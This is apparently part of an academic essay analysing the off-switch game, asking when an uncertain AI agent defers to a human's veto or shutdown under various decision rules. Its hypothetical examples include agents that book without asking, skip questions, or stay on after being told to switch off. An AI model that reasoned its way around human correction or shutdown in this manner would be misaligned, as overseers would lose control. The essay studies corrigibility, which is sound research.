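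Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates the theorem with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for someone. It thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking is worth 10 on average, while doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that she approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Neth then makes the assistant more confident by changing the range to between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is now worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so asking is still better, but only by 0.5.

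The agent's uncertainty produces this result only if the human's answer depends on u. If the answer were unrelated to u, asking would amount to a random choice between acting and stopping, which could never beat the better of the two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an agent's incentive to defer depends both on its uncertainty about what the human wants and on its assumption that she is good at choosing it.

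### Asking wins without pessimism

When the human never errs, a simpler argument for asking works without a prior. If u is 30, asking and acting both yield 30 and stopping yields 0. If u is −20, asking and stopping both yield 0 and acting yields −20. Whatever u is, asking yields at least as much as either alternative, so by the monotonicity axiom, an agent with any set of priors ranks asking at least as high as acting or stopping.

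The same is true of every other rule that satisfies monotonicity. An extreme optimist, who ranks each option by its highest expected utility over the set, also ranks asking first or tied for first. So deference in this game comes from dominance, meaning that asking is at least as good as the other options in every state. An agent's choice to ask here is therefore no evidence that it is pessimistic.

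However, monotonicity allows ties, and pessimism makes them more likely. Let q be the probability that the human would welcome the hotel. Suppose, as in Neth's second version (where q is 0.9), that the booking is worth 45 on average if she would welcome it and −5 if she would not. Acting is then worth 45q − 5(1 − q), or 50q − 5, and asking is worth 45q. Both values rise with q, so a maxmin agent evaluates both options at the lowest q in its set. If even one prior in the set has q = 0, asking is worth 0, the same as stopping. An agent with a single prior reaches this tie only if it is certain that the booking is unwelcome.

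If asking carries any penalty, however small, the agent then stops without asking. It evaluates asking as though the answer were certain to be no, so asking has no benefit over stopping.

In practice, asking usually takes time and effort. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, point out that the human has to listen to the proposal and think about it while the agent waits. They imagine a household robot that asks whether to switch itself off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would probably never do anything unwelcome, but it would be practically useless. An agent that maximises expected utility will skip some of these questions, and they doubt that we should want it to ask them all.

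We can extend the hotel example to show how pessimism affects the agent's willingness to ask. (These figures, like the later ones for sets of priors, are not Neth's.) Suppose asking reduces the payoff by c, and let q be the lowest probability in the agent's set. The agent asks as long as c is below both 5(1 − q) and 45q. This limit on c rises from 0.5 when q is 0.9 to 2.5 when q is 0.5 and 4.5 when q is 0.1, then falls to 2.25 when q is 0.05 and 0 when q is 0. So a moderately pessimistic agent values an answer more than a confident one does, but the most pessimistic agent, with q = 0, doesn't value it at all.

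The dominance argument also depends on the game ending after one decision. Freedman and Gleave describe a game of 100 rounds in which one action is worth −1 and another is worth 1. The agent proposes the bad action and the human tells it to switch off. Obeying would be optimal if there were only one round, but with 99 rounds left the agent could still learn about the good action, so the optimal agent stays on and proposes that action next. Freedman and Gleave restore obedience by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without switching the agent off. If the human still switches it off, the agent can infer that it has nothing better to offer.

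### When the answer may be wrong

Asking no longer dominates once the human's answer can be wrong. Neth gives several reasons why it might be. The assistant may mishear "yes" as "no", or the human may be lying, deceiving herself or sending a misleading signal for strategic reasons. Suppose the answer is wrong with probability e, whether or not she would welcome the hotel. She then vetoes some welcome bookings and approves some unwelcome ones, so asking is worth

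45q(1 − e) − 5(1 − q)e.

At q = 0.9, the value of asking is 40.5 − 41e, compared with 40 for booking without asking. Asking is better only if e is below about 1.2 per cent.

The threshold is this low because the assistant is confident and has little to lose. Suppose e is 2 per cent. A veto then lowers the probability that she would welcome the hotel from 90 per cent to about 16 per cent. But a welcome booking gains nine times as much as an unwelcome one loses, so booking would still be worth about 2.8 on average after the veto. The assistant therefore prefers not to give her a veto. (If it could hear her answer and then decide for itself, it would lose nothing by listening, but it would book the hotel whatever she said.)

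Neth adds that a similar example exists for any error rate above zero, if the agent is confident enough. In the hotel example, the threshold error rate is (1 − q)/(1 + 8q), which is about 0.1 per cent at q = 0.99.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already considered a human who makes mistakes, though mostly small ones. In their model she approves the action with probability

π(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u/β)),

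so she errs often when little is at stake and rarely when a lot is. A larger β makes her more erratic. If the agent's prior for u is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of asking is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(u)] − |μ| × P(correction).

Here π′(u) is the rate at which her chance of approving rises with u, and a correction is an answer that overrules what the agent would have done by itself. The term σ² × E[π′(u)] grows with the agent's uncertainty and with how closely her answers follow u. The term |μ| × P(correction) is what the agent would expect to lose if her corrections were unrelated to u. When μ is zero, the agent has no preference between acting and stopping, so it expects to lose nothing by asking even a very erratic human.

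"The Off-Switch Game" gives a toddler alone in a self-driving car on the way to preschool as an example of a bad judge. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. One could therefore object to Neth that an agent with good reason to expect a wrong answer should not defer. Neth agrees that the agent's reasoning is acceptable if its prior is reasonable. But the game was meant to avoid the need to specify the human's reward function correctly. If the human can err, whether the agent defers depends on its prior over her preferences, and that prior is presumably just as hard to specify.

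The off-switch game belongs to a wider framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, had made the related point that the first version of an advanced system may contain errors, and we want it to accept correction in spite of them. In a comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Gleave gives the example of an agent convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. If she asks for chocolate, the agent may attribute her request to a bias against admitting her plain tastes.

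An agent can also be too uncertain. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the agent's uncertainty in simulations, the game's average value was highest when the uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty gave the agent more incentive to ask but made it less useful, and the loss was larger when the agent had more actions to choose from.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more optimistic about cases where the stakes are extreme. He argues that a request to shut down is credible evidence that continuing could be catastrophic, and that an agent that accounts for it will often prefer to shut down. The hotel example supports him if we raise the stakes. Suppose the average loss from an unwelcome booking is 500 instead of 5, with q still at 0.9 and e at 2 per cent. Acting is then worth −9.5 and asking about 38.7, so the agent asks.

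This works only if the agent already considers the large loss possible. An agent whose prior excludes that loss will treat the veto as a probable mistake, and Neth worries about this kind of failure. Thorstad replies that anyone who expects such a failure has to explain why an otherwise capable agent would be so badly confused about human preferences, or care so little about them, even after an emphatic warning.

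### Doubt about her wishes and doubt about her answers

Neth's assistant has a single prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also use one throughout, but they end by suggesting that researchers look for agents that do well against a class of possible human policies. A maxmin agent with a range of error rates is one such agent.

We can give the assistant a range for q and a range for e, and assume that any value of one can occur with any value of the other. Asking becomes less valuable as q falls and as e rises, so its worst case combines the lowest q with the highest e. The worst case for acting depends only on the lowest q.

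Suppose q lies between 0.5 and 0.9. Acting is worth 20, and asking is worth 22.5 − 25e, where e is the highest error rate, so the agent asks as long as e is below 10 per cent. With a single prior at q = 0.9, it stopped asking when the error rate reached 1.2 per cent. The table shows the results for other ranges.

| Range of q | Highest e | Act | Ask | Stop | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 5% | 20 | 21.25 | 0 | Ask |
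| 0.5 to 0.9 | 20% | 20 | 17.5 | 0 | Act |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 20% | 10 | 10.1 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.05 to 0.9 | 20% | −2.5 | 0.85 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.05 to 0.9 | 40% | −2.5 | −0.55 | 0 | Stop |

Ambiguity about preferences favours asking over acting. If the human errs up to 20 per cent of the time, the agent books the hotel without permission when q can fall to 0.5, but asks when q can fall to 0.3. A lower q lowers the expected utility of acting more than that of asking, because the human, when asked, vetoes most unwelcome bookings.

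Ambiguity about reliability makes asking less attractive, because a higher e lowers the value of asking without changing the value of acting or stopping. If the agent doesn't ask, it acts when the lowest q is above 0.1, since acting then has a positive value, and stops when the lowest q is below 0.1. Making the agent more pessimistic about everything at once can therefore lead to any of the three choices.

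The agent's choice also depends on which mistakes it expects the human to make. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the normal distribution and the particular formula for noise. The human has only two possible answers, so a wrong answer is always the one that someone with the opposite preferences would give. They therefore model an error-prone human as a rational one whose utility function is sometimes reversed. The agent's choice then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is welcome, its average value when welcome and when unwelcome, and the probability that the human answers correctly in each case.

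In the hotel example, let f be the probability that she vetoes a welcome booking and g the probability that she approves an unwelcome one. Asking is worth

45q(1 − f) − 5(1 − q)g.

When asking carries no penalty, it is at least as good as acting if the human never vetoes a welcome booking, because the worst she can do is approve everything. It is at least as good as stopping if she never approves an unwelcome booking, because the worst she can do then is veto everything. So an agent that prefers acting to asking must be allowing for mistaken vetoes, and one that prefers stopping to asking must be allowing for mistaken approvals. A designer who wants the agent to ask would need to find out which of these errors the agent overestimates.

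### A human who approves what she dislikes

The calculations so far assume a limit on how often the human errs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the agent can't learn this limit from her behaviour alone.

They describe a human by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, so it contains all her skill and all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Now define a reversed planner, −p, which does with any reward function what p would do with its negative:

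−p(R) = p(−R).

It follows that −p(−R) = p(R). Someone who is good at getting what she wants behaves in every situation exactly like someone who wants the opposite and systematically does the wrong thing, so further observation can't tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows everything the person being observed would do.

Simplicity gives us little reason to reject the reversed description, even though it seems contrived. If we measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, reversing both parts adds very little. The two descriptions are therefore about equally simple in any reasonable programming language, although one can construct odd languages in which they are not. Some absurd descriptions are close to the simplest of all, such as one in which the human wants nothing and her planner produces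 her actual behaviour whatever the reward.

Believable descriptions are probably much more complex, because they have to specify her biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full description would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They prove the result about reversal, but the claim that believable descriptions are more complex is a conjecture they support with arguments.

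The result also applies to the off-switch game, because approvals and vetoes are behaviour. Let u be the action's value on the ordinary reading, in which the human approves what she likes. On the reversed reading, the action's value is −u, and she approves it exactly when it is bad for her.

| Option | Payoff on the ordinary reading | Payoff on the reversed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Act | u | −u |
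| Ask | max(u, 0) | −max(u, 0) |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agent uses the widest set of priors over both readings and all possible values of u. Any gain from acting or asking under one reading is an equal loss under the other, so neither option can have a worst case above 0. Stopping is always worth 0, so nothing beats it. If u might be positive, asking is strictly worse than stopping. Follow-up questions don't help, because the reversed human would answer those the wrong way round too.

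An agent with a single prior that gives each reading a probability of one half is no better off. Every option has an expected value of 0, so the agent has no reason to choose one over another.

Stopping wins here partly because it scores zero under both readings, the baseline chosen in the leaking-pipe example. It is not safe in every sense. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about an agent that knows nothing about the true reward function. Whatever such an agent does, including nothing, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

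A fairly weak assumption avoids this problem. Suppose that, whatever the value of u, every prior gives the reversed reading a probability of at most δ, where δ is below one half. Allowing for the reversed reading then multiplies every positive worst-case value by 1 − 2δ and leaves the ranking of the options unchanged. With q between 0.5 and 0.9, no other errors and δ = 0.2, the worst-case value of asking falls from 22.5 to 13.5 and that of acting from 20 to 12, so the agent still asks.

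Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observation alone can't justify them. They suggest that people share many of these assumptions, which would explain why we often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Their result implies that some of the agent's confidence in the human's answers has to come from its designer rather than from data about her, but it doesn't imply that every cautious agent will freeze.

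### When the agent has private information

Even a perfectly rational human can give an unhelpful answer if she doesn't know what the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the game to cases where each side sees only part of the situation.

In the main example, a human wants to delete some files, and an assistant has obtained code for the job. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or version 2.0, and the code is equally likely to be legacy code written for 1.0 or modern code written for 2.0. She knows the version but not the type of code, and the assistant knows the type of code but not the version. Not running the code gives a payoff of 0, and running it gives the following payoffs.

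| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should veto on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average payoff is then 1. Suppose instead that the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, and the human gives the same answers as before. The average payoff rises to 1.75, which is higher than with any other pair of strategies.

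Dominance fails here because asking no longer yields max(u, 0) in every state. The human vetoes legacy code on the version where it works and approves it on the version where it doesn't. By asking only about modern code, the assistant also signals to her which type of code it has.

Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is an optimal strategy if the agent knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't, and that never asking is an optimal strategy if the human knows nothing relevant that the agent doesn't. The agent does not always ask more as the human becomes better informed.

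One variant of the example has versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the whole number, the optimal assistant asks about only one of the two types of code, and the average payoff rises to 4/3. Her extra knowledge lets the pair avoid the one disastrous case and run the code in all the others, but only if the assistant sometimes acts without asking her.

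Communication can have the same effect. In some games, letting the agent send one more type of message takes it from always asking to almost never asking. Unlimited communication solves the problem, because an agent that can tell the human everything it has seen can always leave the decision to her. In the original file example, she would then approve only the two compatible combinations, for an average payoff of 2.

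The assistant in these examples acts unasked because doing so raises the human's payoff, so it isn't obvious that anything has gone wrong. Garber and colleagues answer that the payoff in the model may not capture everything she cares about. They leave open how often such situations arise in the real world.

Pessimism doesn't make the assistant ask in the file example. Suppose it has seen that the code is legacy, expects the human to answer as before, and considers a range of probabilities v that her system is version 2.0. Running the code is worth 3 − 4v, and stopping is worth 0. Asking is worth −v, because she would approve only on version 2.0, where the code fails. If v could be as high as 0.8, the worst case is −0.2 for running the code and −0.8 for asking, so the assistant stops. Asking is never better than stopping for any range of v.

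*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes making deference an objective in its own right, so that it doesn't depend on the agent's uncertainty. The agent has separate utility functions for deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and its task. Their weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a failure to defer. One theorem shows that such an agent accepts correction in a single round of the partially observable game. However, the agent asks even when acting alone would serve the human better. In the file example, an assistant that always asks and can't tell her which code it has gets an average payoff of 1 instead of 1.75.

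## Other rules an ambiguity-averse agent could follow

The maxmin rule is only one way to choose with a set of priors. To compare it with its rivals, we can keep Neth's hotel payoffs and one set of priors fixed and change only the rule. The booking is again worth 45 if the human would welcome it and −5 if she would not. Suppose the probability q that she would welcome it lies between 0.3 and 0.9, and the probability e that her answer is wrong lies between 0 and 0.15, with every combination possible. (These ranges, and all the results calculated from them below, are additions to Neth's example.)

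### One set, several rules

The highest and lowest expected utilities of each option occur at the corners of the set. Stopping is worth 0 everywhere.

| q | e | Act | Ask | Ask minus act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 10 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 10 | 10.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 40 | 34.35 | −5.65 |

The maxmin agent compares the worst-case values, 10.95 for asking and 10 for acting, so it asks. An agent with a single prior at the midpoint, where q is 0.6 and e is 0.075, gets 25 from acting and 24.825 from asking, so it acts. They choose differently because of the last row, where the human would very probably welcome the booking but often vetoes it by mistake. Each option's value at the midpoint is the average of its four corner values, so it includes the loss from asking in the last row. The maxmin agent ignores that loss because asking has its lowest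 value in another row.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a weighted average of the worst and best cases:

V(f) = α × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility).

With α = 1 this is the maxmin rule, and with α = 0 it is pure optimism. In the hotel example the agent asks at every α, because asking has both a better worst case than acting (10.95 against 10) and a better best case (40.5 against 40). Even a pure optimist asks, since it expects the human to answer correctly. If the human might err up to 25 per cent of the time, the worst case for asking falls to 9.25. The agent then asks only when α is below 0.4, so a maxmin agent acts without asking.

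Hurwicz's rule applies the same mixture of optimism and pessimism to everything the agent doesn't know. Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2019), in *Boolean Representations of Preferences under Ambiguity*, analyse a more flexible rule,

V(f) = max over P in 𝒫 of min over μ in P of E_μ[u(f)],

where 𝒫 is a collection of sets of priors. They describe it as a game in which one part of the decision maker, Optimism, picks a set P, and another part, Pessimism, picks a prior μ from that set. They prove that an agent can be represented in this way exactly when it satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms other than uncertainty aversion, provided it isn't indifferent among all acts.

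This rule allows an agent to be pessimistic about the human's wishes and optimistic about her answers. If Pessimism picks q and Optimism picks e, asking is worth 13.5 and acting is worth 10, so the agent asks. If Optimism picks q and Pessimism picks e, asking is worth 34.35 and acting is worth 40, so the agent acts. Frick and colleagues cite experiments in which people can like or dislike ambiguity depending on how familiar they are with its source, and show that Hurwicz's rule can't produce this pattern.

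Under minimax regret, the agent chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, rather than the one whose lowest expected value is highest. An option's regret under a prior is the amount by which it falls short of the best option under that prior. The largest regret is 3.5 for acting (first row of the table), 5.65 for asking (last row), and 40.5 for stopping, so the agent acts. It would also act if we measured regret against the choice of someone who knew the human's wishes for certain, since the largest regrets for acting and asking would then be 3.5 and 6.15.

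These rules differ in how reliable the human has to be for the agent to ask. With everything else unchanged, the maxmin agent asks when the highest error rate is below about 20.6 per cent, the midpoint agent when it is below 13.8 per cent, and the minimax-regret agent when it is below 9.8 per cent.

Regret also depends on options that the agent doesn't choose. Suppose it could book a simpler room worth 16 under every prior. The largest regret from acting rises to 6, while the largest regret from asking stays at 5.65, so the agent now asks. It doesn't book the simpler room, which has a largest regret of 24.5.

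### Rules that leave options unranked

The rules above always give a complete ranking, but Truman Bewley proposed a rule that can leave some options unranked. It says that an agent should leave its default only for an option that is better under every prior. In the hotel example, asking is better than acting in three rows of the table and worse in the fourth, so an agent will keep whichever of the two is its default. If its default is to stop, it will switch, because acting and asking are both better than stopping under every prior, but the rule doesn't determine which of them it should choose.

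Under Bewley's rule, the agent's behaviour therefore depends heavily on the default. If acting is the default, the agent asks only when the highest error rate is below about 1.2 per cent. If asking is the default, the agent never acts without permission if its set includes a human who makes no mistakes. A designer could get deference by making asking the default, without making the agent pessimistic.

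Unanimous comparisons of this kind can also be found in the choices of agents that rank all acts. Frick and colleagues, following earlier work by Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, call f unambiguously preferred to g if f stays at least as good as g when both are mixed with any third act in the same proportions. In the class of preferences they study, f is unambiguously preferred to g exactly when its expected utility is at least as high as g's under every prior the agent considers relevant. So an observer could, in principle, recover the set of priors from an agent's choices even if the agent isn't pessimistic.

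E-admissibility, a rule associated with the philosopher Isaac Levi, permits any option that is best under at least one prior in the set. In the hotel example, it permits asking and acting but not stopping. A more lenient rule, maximality, permits any option unless some other option is better under every prior.

In the example of the human who likes either tea or coffee, the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and the agent considers every probability that she likes tea. The three rules disagree if the agent can also bring water, which is worth 0.4 to her in either case. Under every prior, the better of tea and coffee has an expected value of at least 0.5, so water is never the best choice and E-admissibility rules it out. Maximality permits water because neither tea nor coffee beats it under every prior. The maxmin rule requires water if the agent can't toss a coin to choose between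 tea and coffee.

### Smooth ambiguity

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed a rule in 2005 that takes every prior into account but gives extra importance to those under which an option does badly:

V(f) = Σ over P in C of μ(P) × φ(E_P[u(f)]).

Here μ(P) is the weight the agent gives to prior P, and φ is an increasing function. If φ is linear, the rule reduces to expected utility under the weighted average of the priors. If φ is concave, the agent is averse to ambiguity, and as the concavity becomes extreme, the rule approaches the minimum expected utility over the priors with positive weight.

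If the four corners of the hotel set have equal weights and φ is the square root, asking scores 4.80 and acting 4.74, so the agent asks, although it would act if φ were linear. If the last row instead has a weight of 70 per cent and the others 10 per cent each, acting scores 5.69 and asking 5.44, so the agent acts.

To use this rule, the agent needs probabilities for different views of the human's wishes and reliability. It may not have them, since an agent usually keeps a set of priors because it can't say how likely each one is. Someone also has to choose the shape of φ in relation to the scale of the human's utility. The rule's advantage is that adding a far-fetched prior with a very small weight usually changes the result only slightly.

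### The off-switch problem as a signalling game

So far the priors have been given in advance. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, study a robot that learns about the human from her choices. In a signalling game, a player with private information sends a message to another player, who then acts. Here the human is the sender, her private information is her utility function ν, and her message is a list of choices between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter.

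The robot begins with a prior over the human's utility function and updates it using her choices. Under this prior, the utilities of any finite set of options follow a joint normal distribution. The robot then considers replacing her usual option o with a new option x. It can implement x, keep o, or defer to her. The robot and the human have the same payoff, so she generally has no reason to mislead it.

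The human is boundedly rational, in that she judges each option's utility with a random error of standard deviation σ. So, as in "The Off-Switch Game", she chooses wrongly mostly when the options differ little in utility. Benavoli and colleagues consider this more realistic than the reversed utility function that Wängberg and colleagues use.

Let m be the robot's average estimate of ν(x) − ν(o), and let s be its standard deviation. Their formulas then simplify. The advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options is

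(s²/τ) × n(m/τ) − |m| × N(−|m|/τ), where τ² = s² + 2σ²,

n is the standard normal density and N is the cumulative distribution. As in the formula from "The Off-Switch Game", the second term is |m| times the probability that the human overrules the robot.

When σ is zero, the formula gives the earlier result for a human who never errs. If she sometimes errs and the robot has no uncertainty about her utility, s is zero, so the first term disappears and the robot doesn't defer unless m is also zero. Uncertainty about her utility is therefore necessary for deference to a fallible human, but it isn't sufficient. With m and σ both equal to 1, the advantage of deferring is about −0.09 when s is 1 and 0.26 when s is 2.

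A robot that treats its single best guess about the human's utility as certain won't defer even if the guess is wrong, because it attributes every disagreement to her errors. Benavoli and colleagues therefore advise against models that give only point predictions, such as standard neural networks. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. The robot that used a point estimate never deferred. Three others, which represented their uncertainty in different ways, sometimes deferred and made similar decisions to one another. The simulations mainly check the theorem, since they generated the human's choices from the model it assumes.

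If communication lowers its payoff, a robot without uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human, because it expects to learn nothing from her answer. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a human who wants to keep her off switch shouldn't penalise the robot for sending messages.

A single prior can supply this uncertainty, so the theorem doesn't require pessimism. In the model, the prior is common knowledge, which Benavoli and colleagues think is unlikely in practice. They leave open whether designers could choose priors that favour deference.

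### When the human cannot compare the options

The human's choices may also look noisy because she has to choose between options she cannot compare. In the longer paper that followed, Benavoli and colleagues model such a human as rational but with two utility functions, ν₁ and ν₂, that rank the options differently. When she must choose, she chooses by wν₁ + (1 − w)ν₂, with a weight w that varies from one occasion to the next.

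Suppose hotel x beats hotel o by 2 on location and loses by 1.9 on price. If the weight the person puts on location averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, she chooses x about 55 per cent of the time. If x also wins by 1.9 on price, she chooses it every time. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will interpret the first case as a weak preference with a lot of noise. If it also uses a point estimate, then by the earlier theorem it won't defer to her, although she has made no mistake. Benavoli and colleagues call current alignment methods "flawed from the start" because the people who compare outputs usually have to pick one.

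Their remedy is to drop completeness, the axiom that any two options can be ranked. The human can then report that she cannot compare two options, and the robot learns both utility functions. The robot ranks one option above another only if the first dominates. Their dominance test has two versions, which correspond to maximality and E-admissibility but use several utility functions instead of several priors.

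The robot could instead rank the hotels by the minimum of their two utilities. With hotel o scored at zero on both, hotel x would have a minimum of −1.9, and the robot would conclude that o is better. That conclusion depends on which hotel we score at zero, whereas dominance doesn't. Dropping completeness also preserves the information that the human has conflicting reasons, which the minimum replaces with a definite ranking she may not share.

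The disadvantage is that dominance often doesn't determine what to do. Benavoli and colleagues prove that no other action dominates deferring if the human is rational, but deferring may not dominate the alternatives either, and then the robot is undecided. Benavoli and colleagues expect the robot to defer more often when it has to learn several utility functions, because this is harder and leaves it more uncertain, but they don't prove this. Making asking the default, as in Bewley's rule, would resolve the cases where the robot is undecided.

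They also study a human who has one utility function but cannot tell two options apart when their utilities are close. If the robot defers, the result could be either option, with a small penalty for her indecision. A robot that defers only if the lower of these payoffs is at least as good as its alternatives defers less readily than one that considers the higher payoff.

One objection to Benavoli and colleagues' approach is that an agent with little information should use a set of probabilities. They reply that this confuses the precision of the probabilities the agent learns with and the precision of the beliefs or preferences it is learning about. In their framework, a robot with a single prior could learn that a human evaluates acts by their lowest expected utility.

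For shutdown commands, they propose a different solution. The robot should never block a shutdown that the human has ordered or cause one that she hasn't. If the value of obeying adds to the value of the task, this requires a bonus for obeying larger than anything the robot could gain from the task. With many tasks, the total gain could exceed any fixed bonus. The bonus also has to depend on her current order, because a robot that learned from choices with no record of her orders would learn whichever preference was more common in the data, and might then block or cause shutdowns.

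They therefore rank options lexicographically, by obedience first and by the task only to break ties. As in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, obedience then doesn't depend on the robot's uncertainty about the task. They acknowledge that strict priorities are hard to apply when consequences are uncertain. For example, any car journey has some chance of killing someone, so an absolute rule against killing could forbid driving. They argue that an order to shut down is clear enough to avoid most of this problem, provided that other arrangements make the shutdown itself safe.

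### Objections to taking the minimum

One objection to the maxmin rule is that a single extreme prior can determine the choice. Suppose we extend the hotel set so that q can be as low as 0.01. The worst case is now −4.5 for acting and −0.36 for asking, so the agent stops. It gives up a possible expected gain of 40.5 from asking to avoid an expected loss of 0.36. A Hurwicz agent would still ask unless α were above about 0.99, and a minimax-regret agent would still act. Frick and colleagues call this reliance on the worst relevant belief a "well-known limitation" of maxmin and several related models.

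Nate Soares (So8res) criticised the maxmin rule in a series of LessWrong posts in 2014. In his main example, a coin has a probability of heads somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. One bet costs 50 cents and pays $1.10 on heads, and another costs the same and pays $1.10 on tails. A maxmin agent rejects each bet on its own, because each has a worst-case expected loss of 6 cents, but accepts the two together for a sure gain of 10 cents. An agent with a single prior always accepts at least one. Soares asked why the maxmin agent wasn't richer, and a friend who defended the rule replied that the agent does better in the worst case.

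Soares attributes much of people's apparent ambiguity aversion to other causes. People who offer bets often know something about the odds, so it is reasonable to be suspicious of them. Risk aversion and loss aversion can also make someone refuse a bet. He concludes that ambiguity aversion in humans is a bias, though it may sometimes be a useful correction for overconfidence.

The suspicion that someone is rigging the odds is a weak reason for pessimism about what a cooperative human wants. An agent with a single prior can already allow for an opponent who chooses the odds after seeing its bet, while a maxmin agent behaves as though it always faces one. But the human's taste in hotels doesn't change to make the agent's choice worse, and the agent may have no evidence that its guesses about her are systematically too favourable.

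The rule also doesn't protect against bad outcomes when their odds are known. Suppose an action has a 99 per cent chance of losing 10 and a 1 per cent chance of gaining 2,100. It is worth 11.1 under every prior, and asking about the hotel is worth 10.95 with the original set of priors, so the maxmin agent would choose the action over asking. If the human would find the frequent losses intolerable, her utility function should already reflect that, and then an agent with a single prior would be cautious too.

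Readers of the posts debated a similar point about software. One preferred a program that takes 150 milliseconds on average and never more than 200 to one that averages 125 but occasionally takes 20 seconds. Another replied that expected utility also favors the first program if a long delay is bad enough. A different reader asked why the agent should take the minimum over the coin's bias but not over how the coin lands, since it knows neither. Taking the minimum over everything unknown would make the agent reject any option with a chance of a loss.

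Defenders can answer that the agent has evidence about some probabilities and not about others. Gilboa (2014) argues in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm* that rationality doesn't require a person to put a probability on every uncertainty. An agent with a single prior may be consistent and still have no good basis for the number it uses. This is a good reason to permit sets of priors, but it doesn't show that the agent should choose by minimum expected utility, since Bewley's rule and E-admissibility use the same sets.

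Defenders respond to the problem of extreme priors by saying that the set should include only priors the agent takes seriously. If everything the agent knows about the human supports a q of at least 0.3, a prior of 0.01 shouldn't be in the set. Some philosophers hold that people should act only on what they know, a norm that Rich (2021) discusses in connection with imprecise probability. Applied here, that norm would suggest keeping exactly the priors that are compatible with the agent's knowledge.

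This answer makes the rule much more reasonable, but the agent's decision then depends heavily on where the set ends. In the hotel example, the maxmin agent asks when the lowest q in the set is 2 per cent but stops when it is 1.9 per cent. Someone who builds such an agent therefore needs to justify excluding a prior without relying on whether they like the resulting decision.

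## Learning from the answer: how a set of priors is updated

So far the agent's set of priors has stayed fixed, and the human's answer has mattered mainly because it decides whether the action goes ahead. The answer is also evidence that the agent can use to revise its probabilities before it chooses for itself. An agent with one prior never expects to do worse by listening first, but a maxmin agent sometimes does, and it may then avoid the answer by acting without asking.

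### Free information and a single prior

Suppose an action is worth 3 to the human if she would welcome it and −1 if she would not. The agent knows that the two cases are equally likely, so acting is worth 1 on average and stopping is worth 0. It can also ask her first. Her answer is truthful with probability t, whether or not she would welcome the action. (The payoffs match those of an urn bet that Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, analyse. The human and her answer are an addition, as are the results calculated from them below.)

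Let t be 0.9 for now. A yes then raises the probability that she would welcome the action to 0.9, and a no lowers it to 0.1. Both answers are equally likely.

| Option | Value after a yes | Value after a no | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 2.6 | −0.6 | 1 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better of the two | 2.6 | 0 | 1.3 |

If the agent chooses now, it has to pick one option for both columns and can get at most 1. If it listens first, it can pick the better option in each column and get 1.3.

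The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds in general. For an agent with a prior P,

Σ over a of P(a) × max over f of E_P[u(f) | a] ≥ max over f of E_P[u(f)],

where a ranges over the possible answers and f over the options. In words, an average of maximums is never below the maximum of the averages. The two sides are equal when no answer would change the agent's choice. Here that happens when t is between 0.25 and 0.75, because the agent would then act even after a no.

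Good's theorem assumes that information is free, meaning that getting it changes neither the available options nor the value of any result. Neth notes that this assumption might fail for an assistant, because making a proposal could change what the human wants. The theorem also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its prior by Bayes' rule.

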